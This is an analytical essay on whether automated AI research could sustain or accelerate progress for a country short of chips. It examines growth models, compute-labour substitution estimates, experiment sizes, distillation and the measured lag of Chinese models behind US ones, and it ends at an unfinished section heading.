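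Most of the one-year result seems to come from the initial jump in pace. If the pace jumped and then stayed constant, any speed-up above sixfold would deliver three years of progress in one, and any above twentyfold would deliver ten. Forethought treats each doubling of the speed-up between 2 and 32 as equally likely, so the chance of exceeding six is 60% and the chance of exceeding twenty is 17%. These are almost identical to the simulated probabilities, although this calculation fixes r at 1.

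Acceleration matters more over shorter periods. In 41% of the runs, three years of progress happened within four months, about twice the share expected at a constant pace.

Acceleration is also mild and short-lived in the median case. Each doubling initially takes about 97% as long as the one before. Forethought lowers r with every doubling so that it reaches zero at the ultimate limit of software. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1, which ends the acceleration, after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit.

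A country short of chips would get a smaller initial speed-up. In Forethought's equation, as in the simpler model, a developer with a tenth of the compute for both researchers and experiments works at about a quarter of the pace. Its median speed-up would be twofold instead of eightfold, measured against the frontier's recent pace. Two years of software progress is equivalent to one year of overall progress, so this developer would roughly match the frontier's recent overall pace with no new chips. On the same constant-pace calculation, it would have around a 10% chance of making three years of progress in one.

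If these numbers hold, they support the view that software alone could maintain today's rate of progress for a time, even in a country with a tenth of the leader's compute. They are much weaker evidence that such a country would see an explosion. They also assume AI that can do all of the research, and a developer that still needed people for part of the work would see a smaller jump.

### The time it takes to train a new model

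In the growth model, a software improvement makes the researchers more productive immediately. In practice, many improvements help only after a developer trains a new model, which takes about three months at the frontier. If training always took this long, progress couldn't keep speeding up.

Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer might cut a run to a third of its length and put the remaining tenfold gain into a better model.

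Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI progress. Without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because one doubling goes into halving the length of a training run, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The slowdown is larger in extreme scenarios, where retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

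That estimate assumes that developers gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly, while a run still takes 100 days, the delay is longer. In one of Forethought's examples, the time until the model reaches infinity rises from 5 months to 16. If runs start at 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the time. Some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, need no retraining and would reduce these delays.

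Retraining would delay a chip-limited country longer than the leader. A training run that takes the leader 100 days would take nearly three years on a tenth of the chips. To match the leader's time, the country would need to make training ten times more efficient. That is more than three doublings, and it couldn't also use them to make its AI more capable. It could train smaller models instead, but then it would start with weaker AI researchers. These limits don't change r, so in the model they delay acceleration but don't prevent it.

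Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) similarly argues that a shortage of good training data won't prevent an intelligence explosion, though it expects two slowdowns. First, today's models learn research methods from millions of human-written explanations and examples, and no such collection will exist for methods that AI invents. Second, once models surpass the best human experts, developers will have to produce better examples than any person can supply.

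Both problems slow each step by about the same proportion, so steps that would have become shorter still do. Generating data takes compute, however, because models must run for longer to produce examples better than the ones they were trained on. The extra compute would be a bigger burden for a country with few chips.

Forethought concedes that a related problem could prevent an explosion. If many improvements are scale-dependent, software progress might be half as fast on fixed compute, which would halve r.

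### How much room software has left

Even if r is high, software can improve only until it reaches its limits, so how long progress lasts depends on how far away they are. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude, with a range from 9 to 17.

They estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 operations while a person grows up and learns. They assume that a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train and would be about as useful per operation as a brain. Matching the brain's efficiency would then mean a 100,000-fold gain.

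AI could also learn more efficiently than the brain does. People spend only a small part of their lives studying, and much of what they study could be better explained. Their lives are also too short to make full use of a brain's size. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a network with as many parameters as the brain has connections would need about 10^15 tokens, while a person takes in perhaps 10^9 pieces of information in thirty years, counting one per second. Davidson and colleagues thought that better data and better learning algorithms might raise efficiency by another four to twelve factors of ten.

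The Forethought simulations use a lower range, six to sixteen factors of ten, partly because they assume that the first AI to automate research will take 10^28 operations to train. A country that automated research with a smaller training run would have less room for improvement afterwards, because it would already have made some of the gains. For example, an AI that could automate research after training with 5 × 10^26 operations, the same compute as Grok 4, would be less than three factors of ten from the brain's efficiency.

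The Chinchilla rule describes artificial networks, and nobody knows whether anything like it holds for brains. Forethought calls the distance to the limits a massive remaining uncertainty and admits that its list involves a fair amount of guesswork. The gains it considers are also far larger than any on record. The largest documented improvement it cites is a hundredfold gain in training efficiency over three years.

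The limits hardly matter for a country whose progress is slowing. In the earlier example, a country with r at 0.7 and a tenth of the leader's researchers would take almost sixty years to gain six factors of ten. If r is above 1, the limits might help the country catch up. The leader would reach them first and stop improving, and the country could eventually reach the same level of software, though it would still have only a tenth of the leader's chips to run it on.

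### How far to trust the equation

Ord accepts that automated research could greatly speed up AI progress but thinks the standard equation makes the most extreme outcomes look too easy to reach. In the equation, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity at a definite date. Nobody expects this to happen literally, and Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback loop as continuous.

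In a real loop, some time passes between one round of improvement and the next. Ord calls this the generation time. If it has a minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any fixed date, so even very large gains in each round can't add up to infinity by then. Progress can still be faster than exponential. For example, an AI system's ability might grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Growth that continued in this pattern would never produce an infinite spike, though readers of the economic literature might conclude that one was coming.

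Ord's argument also limits what evidence about r can prove. Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how the rate of software improvement changes with the level of software over the whole future, and a few years of measurements cover only a small part of that relationship. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is some evidence against, but neither is conclusive unless the equation has the right form. Behaviour also changes sharply near r = 1, and Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 is close to that threshold, with an error range that extends far to either side.

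Another difficulty is that the derivation uses A to measure better software as a larger number of equally good researchers. Ord therefore suggests that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name than "intelligence explosion". The model could underestimate AI progress, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

Tadepalli is less optimistic and models AI's efficiency and capability separately. If only the total amount of labour mattered, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. More efficient AI provides more workers, but they eventually have to wait for people to do the tasks that AI can't. More capable AI takes over those tasks, but without gains in efficiency the same chips have to cover more work. Progress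 therefore accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, a country could end up with a very large automated workforce that can't make the next advance.

These criticisms weaken forecasts of an explosion more than they weaken the claim that progress can continue on a fixed supply of chips. Ord finds it plausible that AI progress would speed up as machines replace people, settle at a fast exponential rate once the time between AI generations can't get any shorter, and level off as software approaches its limits. If that minimum time depended on steps that more chips couldn't speed up, a country with less compute might reach the same rate later and then trail the leader by a roughly constant number of months.

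## The view that compute limits automated research

Many people in the field doubt that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, as the case for software alone assumes they can. Machine learning has little theory for predicting whether a new training method will work, so researchers have to train a model with it and look at the result, which takes chips and time. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers told the interviewer that waiting for experiments would hold back progress even if AI labour were abundant.

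Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, ultimately rejects this objection but states it well. If a laboratory suddenly gained a million excellent AI researchers but no new chips, they would speed up progress by removing bugs, stopping hopeless experiments early and wasting less compute. But once every chip was running a well-designed experiment, a second million researchers would add little. Progress would then slow down again, because ideas get harder to find and the supply of experiments would be fixed.

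A country with few chips might reach that point almost immediately. The developer in the earlier example had 100,000 automated researchers but only 70,000 chips for their experiments.

### A ceiling on research

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that partly replace each other. Applied to AI research, it reads:

R = [a L^ρ + (1 − a) E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is research labour (human or AI), E is experiment compute and a is the weight of labour. ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other, and is easier to interpret when converted to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments if σ is 1 or more, but if σ is below 1, the amount of experiment compute limits output however much labour is added.

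With a = 0.5 and starting values L = E = 1, R starts at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/E). As labour grows without limit while E stays at 1, 0.5/L approaches zero and R approaches 2. For any σ below 1, the ceiling is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting output. The table gives research output as a multiple of its starting level, with experiment compute held constant.

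| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |

Raising σ from 0.83 to 0.91 lifts the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, and economists can rarely measure σ precisely enough to distinguish the two values. A ceiling of 32 would stop an explosion fairly early, while one of 1,024 would barely restrain it. Forethought argues that values of σ between 0.83 and 1 lead to similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But in the table, when labour has grown 10,000-fold, research at σ = 0.83 already runs at less than a sixth of its pace at σ = 1.

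Sceptics have mostly taken their values of σ from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 5. According to Forethought, estimates from elsewhere in the economy give ceilings of roughly 2 to 100.

The ceilings also depend on the weight a. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of spending equals its weight in research. They cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Setting a to one third lowers the ceilings from 2, 4 and 32 to 1.5, 2.3 and 7.6.

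In the growth model, software keeps improving after research output hits a ceiling, but each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β at 0.25, the median in Forethought's simulations, that is 19% longer each time. If the first doubling took four months, ten doublings would take about eight years. A country at the ceiling could therefore see its AI improve for a long time, but progress would no longer accelerate. With σ below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, even for a fixed human workforce, and few people expect that.

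### What wages and chip prices reveal

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on the fact that a company chooses how many people to employ and how much research compute to give them. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that can replace people with compute will shift heavily towards compute. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly shift at all. In symbols,

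ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ.

The baseline estimate is 2.58. At that value, a company would use six times as much compute per employee if compute prices halved, and there would be no ceiling on research.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of an experiment. As models grow, a test may have to grow with them to be informative, so the second version counts how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run the company could afford. A unit of compute became much cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies nevertheless spent a rising share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily do without such experiments. The estimate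 of σ in this version is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments grows too.

The same spending data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a useful experiment has a fixed size or grows with frontier training runs. As evidence against the baseline, Whitfill and Wu note that adding the size of training runs to the equation changed σ greatly, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

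But the second version has a serious problem of its own. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was a third of training compute for every company and year. They took this ratio from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's figures for the same company and year imply almost the reverse, with about nine times as much compute going to other research as to final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, and an error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant. In the second version, however, assuming a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Training compute then explains most of the variation and leaves little for wages and prices to explain, which could push the estimate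 of σ towards zero whatever its true value.

The other data are also rough. The headcounts include operations and product staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they got 2.30 and −0.01, close to the main results. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the baseline estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1 rather than above it and implies a ceiling of about 300.

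Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive. They would like AI companies to randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get and compare the results. Because that is expensive, they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

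According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This is evidence against a σ near zero, because a company would be unlikely to make that change if AI labour were useless without more experiments. But the share may have started from almost nothing, so we can't tell from this increase whether σ is 0.67 or 1.

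### Can researchers learn from smaller experiments?

Forethought doubts that experiments have to be near frontier size, because researchers can extrapolate from small runs. It also notes that training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run fewer frontier-sized experiments now than it could ten years ago. Forethought argues that if the number of these experiments limited algorithmic progress, progress should have slowed over that period, and it hasn't.

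This is a good argument against a σ of zero for frontier-sized experiments. It is weaker evidence about a country whose stock of chips has stopped growing, because over those ten years experiments became larger in absolute terms and companies hired many more researchers. Automation could replace the additional researchers but not the additional compute that larger experiments need.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined the size of the experiments behind 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could do in a little over a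 day.

A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation. Many of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a short test is enough. But some still need a lot of hardware at once. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across many chips, ran on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett also found that limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out about half of the 36 improvements, as would limiting each to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of work.

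The conclusion about export controls goes further than the data. Half of the improvements may account for much more or much less than half of the progress, since Barnett didn't weight them by how much each one helped. The totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an idea built on, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and anything that closed laboratories kept secret. Small tests may also miss improvements that help only in large training runs. But most of these researchers had little reason to save compute, and a shortage would have pushed them to run smaller tests and stop bad ones sooner.

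The requirements are also rising. Among improvements that took a measurable amount of computation, the total required grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. Barnett expects that, if the trend continues, the median project in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. The developer with 70,000 chips for experiments could complete about 70 such projects a month. If requirements kept growing at that rate and it had the same chips, it could complete only about four a month in 2031. The leader, with ten times the chips, would fall from 700 a month to over 40.

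Part of that growth probably reflects the hardware researchers had available, because projects with more hardware used more computation. The growth has also been slower than the roughly fivefold yearly growth of frontier training runs, so experiments have been shrinking relative to the models they are meant to improve. That supports Forethought's view that researchers can extrapolate from small runs, at least for the kind of ideas that ended up in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

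### Can AI choose better experiments?

A researcher who picks the right experiment first needs to run fewer experiments. In the formula, this has the same effect as increasing E, so the ceiling rises in proportion. If σ is 0.67 and each experiment becomes ten times as informative, the ceiling rises from 4 to 40.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how efficiently AI uses experiment compute compared with human experts. An AI model proposed experiments and interpreted the results on eight research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single H100 for up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt was the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. That multiplier has doubled about every three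 months among leading models since December 2025. If the trend held, the multiplier would be large enough to offset a tenfold shortage of experiment compute in little more than six months.

The benefit to a country with limited compute may be smaller than this suggests. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback, and they found no acceleration when they compared final scores without regard to compute. The 2.3 multiplier also applies to experiments run one after another, so it means getting the same result in less than half the time on the same chip, not in the same time on fewer chips. And if the leader has equally good AI researchers, better choices would help the country keep progressing but not catch up.

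AI agents still waste a lot of compute. *ComputeWise* (2026) found that eight leading models used only 52% of their chip time for work the answer required. One run in four took at least twice as long as it would have with a careful schedule. Removing all this waste would nearly double the useful work a chip does, but a laboratory can make that gain only once. The gain may also be harder to achieve than it sounds, since other researchers found that reminding agents to use their hardware lowered their scores.

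*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that compute isn't the bottleneck. When OpenAI's Codex agent used eight H100s instead of slower A6000 chips for eight research projects, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. The study attributes the drop to the agent's experiment design. This is better evidence about the agent than about compute, because an agent that designs poor experiments gains little from more compute. Compute should matter more once the agent's designs improve.

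In the Forethought interviews, researchers guessed that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, partly by choosing and designing experiments better, but they stressed how uncertain they were. On this evidence, choosing better experiments could plausibly offset much of a tenfold shortage of compute, but nothing yet suggests that the gains would continue indefinitely.

### Do experiments get cheaper as software improves?

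If a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models. Better software would then increase both inputs, L and E, and R doubles when both of them double. Forethought says this removes the basis for the objection, which depends on one essential input staying fixed.

An efficiency gain reduces the compute needed for experiments only if researchers keep testing models of the same ability. If they need experiments that use, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run, each experiment will take as much compute as before. The largest run produces a more capable model with the same compute, so the experiments have to test more capable models too. A country that wanted to make today's AI cheaper could keep testing models of the same ability and benefit fully from tests that need less compute, but a country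 trying to push beyond today's AI might not be able to.

Algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year, yet the compute used to develop a typical new improvement rose. Barnett's data suggest that researchers, with chips plentiful, mostly chose to run larger experiments rather than similar ones with less compute. A country short of chips would choose differently, but nobody has shown how well that works over many years.

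Efficiency gains also have to reduce the compute that experiments need. Software that only reduces the compute needed to run a finished model lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, but a training experiment still takes as much compute as before. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, is below 1, whichever of the two grows more slowly will eventually determine the pace of progress.

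### Other doubts about the ceiling

Forethought points out that economists estimate σ from changes in the number of workers, not in how clever or fast they are. It cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The estimates do have this gap, but cleverer researchers presumably make faster progress largely by running better experiments, so the gain from cleverer researchers overlaps with the gain from better selection.

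Most estimates of σ rest on data in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two. An explosion would multiply labour by many thousands. Forethought reasonably calls such an extrapolation heroic, but the criticism applies equally to the σ of 1 in its own simulations.

Over longer periods, economists tend to find higher values of σ, perhaps because companies reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers could do this in days or weeks. They might, for example, focus on scaffolding, the software that organises a model's work and gives it tools, because testing it takes no training runs. Progress could then continue as long as compute didn't hold back at least one line of research. This seems the most promising of these further replies for a country with few chips, although such tests still use inference compute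 and nobody knows how much scaffolding can improve AI.

Forethought also finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress less than 10-fold, and rather implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. It therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This estimate rests on an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and it fits badly with the interviewees' guesses of a 2- to 20-fold speedup. If those guesses were the maximum possible speedups, they would imply a σ between 0.5 and 0.81, though the interviewees weren't asked to imagine unlimited labour.

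Even after considering all these replies, Forethought gave only a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

### A fifth or a tenth of the compute

With σ at 1 and equal weights, research slows by the square root of any cut in experiment compute. A country with a fifth of the leader's compute and an equally good human workforce would improve its algorithms about 2.2 times more slowly. A survey for AI 2027 implies that experiments matter slightly less, which lowers the figure to 2.

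Automation makes the shortage more harmful because the researchers now need chips too. With a fifth of the compute, a country can run only a fifth as many AI researchers as well as a fifth as many experiments. If duplicated work means that the researchers' combined effort also grows only with the square root of their number, having fewer of them slows research by a further factor of 1.5, for a total of 3.3. Rounding this up to about 3.5 is reasonable, since experiments probably matter more once researchers are plentiful, and a chip shortage could also make each AI researcher slower.

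By the same calculation, a country with a tenth of the compute would do research 3.2 times more slowly with human researchers and 5.6 times more slowly with automated ones. The earlier estimate of a quarter of the leader's pace is a smaller slowdown than 5.6 times because it assumed diminishing returns to experiments as well as to researchers. Parrack's estimate that 3.5 times as much compute makes research 1.9 times as fast matches the square-root rule for human researchers. After full automation, the same compute advantage would make research about 2.6 times as fast.

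These figures all assume that σ is 1. If σ is lower, the country has a lower ceiling and also gains less from automation, because it is already short of experiments for its researchers. The next table compares the leader with a country that has as many human researchers but a tenth of the experiment compute. It shows the factor by which each side's research output would grow if AI labour became unlimited.

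| σ | Leader | Country with a tenth of the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 12 |

If σ is below about 0.77, no number of AI researchers could bring the country to the leader's pre-automation research output. Moving chips from AI researchers to experiments would help only a little, because under AI 2027's compute allocation, switching off every AI researcher would increase experiment compute by less than a third. Halving the compute that each experiment needs would double the country's maximum research output, so its AI researchers would be more useful designing tests that need less compute and choosing better tests than generating more ideas to test.

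## The view that a follower can keep advancing by learning from the leader

A country without enough compute to run all the experiments it needs can still use the results of the leader's experiments. It would only have to turn the leader's discoveries into models of its own, which takes much less compute than making the discoveries, and it could keep doing so for as long as the leader kept making new ones.

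Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes this as China's plan, which some observers call "fast follow". China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production and accept models one to two years behind America's in the meantime. It would try to compensate by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner. A lag of one to two years may be bearable in ordinary times, but it could be decisive if the leader's AI were about to improve itself very quickly.

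### Inventing, copying and distilling

In April 2026, Epoch AI examined three ways a laboratory with little compute could narrow the gap with the leaders: inventing better algorithms faster than they do, copying their algorithms, or training on the outputs of their models. Each works only if it benefits the follower more than the leader, because a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold if both gain equally.

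A follower can overtake the leader only by inventing something new. With a tenth of the leader's training compute, a country needs more than ten times the leader's algorithmic efficiency to overtake it. Copying all of the leader's algorithms would only match the leader's efficiency, leaving the country with a tenth of the leader's effective compute. Training on a stronger model's outputs, usually called distillation, passes on abilities that the stronger model already has. A student model can surpass its teacher after further training, but the extra ability has to come from the follower's own compute and methods. However, Epoch AI thinks catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later, because a follower close behind needs a smaller breakthrough.

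A shortage of computing power might make a laboratory more inventive. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, devised an attention mechanism that needs less memory and a simpler method of reinforcement learning, and a company with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails. But the leading laboratories can test more ideas, and some of the best ideas help most in large runs. The leaders also pay researchers more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came from Google and OpenAI, so Epoch AI expects laboratories with less computing power to invent more slowly, if anything. This history is weaker evidence for that view than it seems, because companies that make big discoveries also attract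 the money to buy chips.

Copying has a better record. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, took 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, explains that companies query each other's models, read each other's papers and hire away each other's researchers, which keeps all the large developers within about a year of one another.

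But copying takes time. Even a laboratory that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a training run of perhaps three months to use it, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. The leader can also copy, especially from Chinese developers that publish their models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. Epoch AI doubts that copying favours the follower enough to offset a tenfold shortage of computing power.

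Distillation looks the most useful of the three. Epoch AI compares R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token, with smaller models trained on its outputs. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97.3%, and 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 71.5%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science. In mathematics, distillation cut pretraining compute by a factor of a hundred or more. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI thinks the reduction is several-fold, enough to narrow a tenfold gap but not to close it.

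Distillation takes much less data than pretraining. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, whereas pretraining Chinchilla took about 1.4 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. But distillation alone probably can't produce a strong reasoning model, because such models also learn by trial and error in reinforcement learning. The follower has to supply the computing power for that training itself.

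A follower can also use the leader's models to do research. US security agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write, analyse and refine its own software. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories using American models to speed up their AI research more generally. A country short of chips would be running some of its automated research on the leader's chips, for as long as the leader allowed it.

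### What a tenfold gap means in months

If two developers have equally good algorithms and their effective compute grows at the same rate, the time between them is

lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth of effective compute)

The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency perhaps two- to threefold, so effective compute has grown roughly 10- to 15-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in a year at tenfold growth, or in about 10 months at 15-fold growth. Astral Codex Ten's figure of one to two years for the same gap corresponds to slower growth, between about threefold and tenfold a year.

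The follower's lag stays constant only if its compute grows as fast as the leader's. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the follower's training compute stays flat while efficiency triples every year on both sides, this time because the follower copies every new algorithm immediately. If the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the lag lengthens by about seven months every year. The follower's AI still keeps improving, whatever the returns to automated research, as long as the leader keeps inventing algorithms that leak to the follower.

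### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

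Part of the difference arises because an average since 2023 includes the long gap before Chinese developers had reasoning models. The best open-weight models of mid-2026 were Chinese, so on the same index Chinese models were probably no more than about four months behind then.

Score gaps are also hard to convert into months. The four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of 8 index points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. Both lags can be right if the frontier was temporarily rising faster than its trend, since 8 points in four months is 24 points a year.

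The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn four months into nearly eight. Some of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faults at those companies can lower the scores.

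The lag also varies by skill. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its scores on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 on which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking tasks such as developing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason, which fits the evidence that distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

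All of these lags are shorter than the 10 to 12 months that a tenfold compute gap would produce. At current growth rates, a four-month lag corresponds to a little over a twofold gap in effective compute, and an eight-month lag to a gap of roughly five- or sixfold. If Chinese developers have a tenth of the leaders' compute, they have closed part of the gap through efficiency, which would fit Epoch AI's guess about distillation. But Parrack estimates that a leading US laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which would produce a lag of about six months even without distillation. We therefore can't tell from the measured lags how much Chinese developers have gained from American models.

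### The distillation dispute

The US government thinks Chinese AI companies owe a great deal to American models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), issued in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide who is sending the requests, and tried to obtain the models' reasoning as well as their answers. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They accept that it is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

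The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later versions of the DeepSeek models may explain the mismatch. In a joint investigation with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reached a conclusion similar to the agencies', that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

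Chinese officials had already answered the charge in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. US officials warned there that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Government documents encouraged distillation but did not tell companies to use American models for it.

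In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University demonstrated distillation on a small scale. They selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to a company short of compute because it can use one expensive query again and again. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

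A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side estimated the size of its effect. If distillation makes training three times as efficient, the gain equals about five or six months of progress at current growth rates. Distillation could then be the largest single factor even though Chinese developers would still have to do most of the work themselves.

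### If the leaders stop sharing

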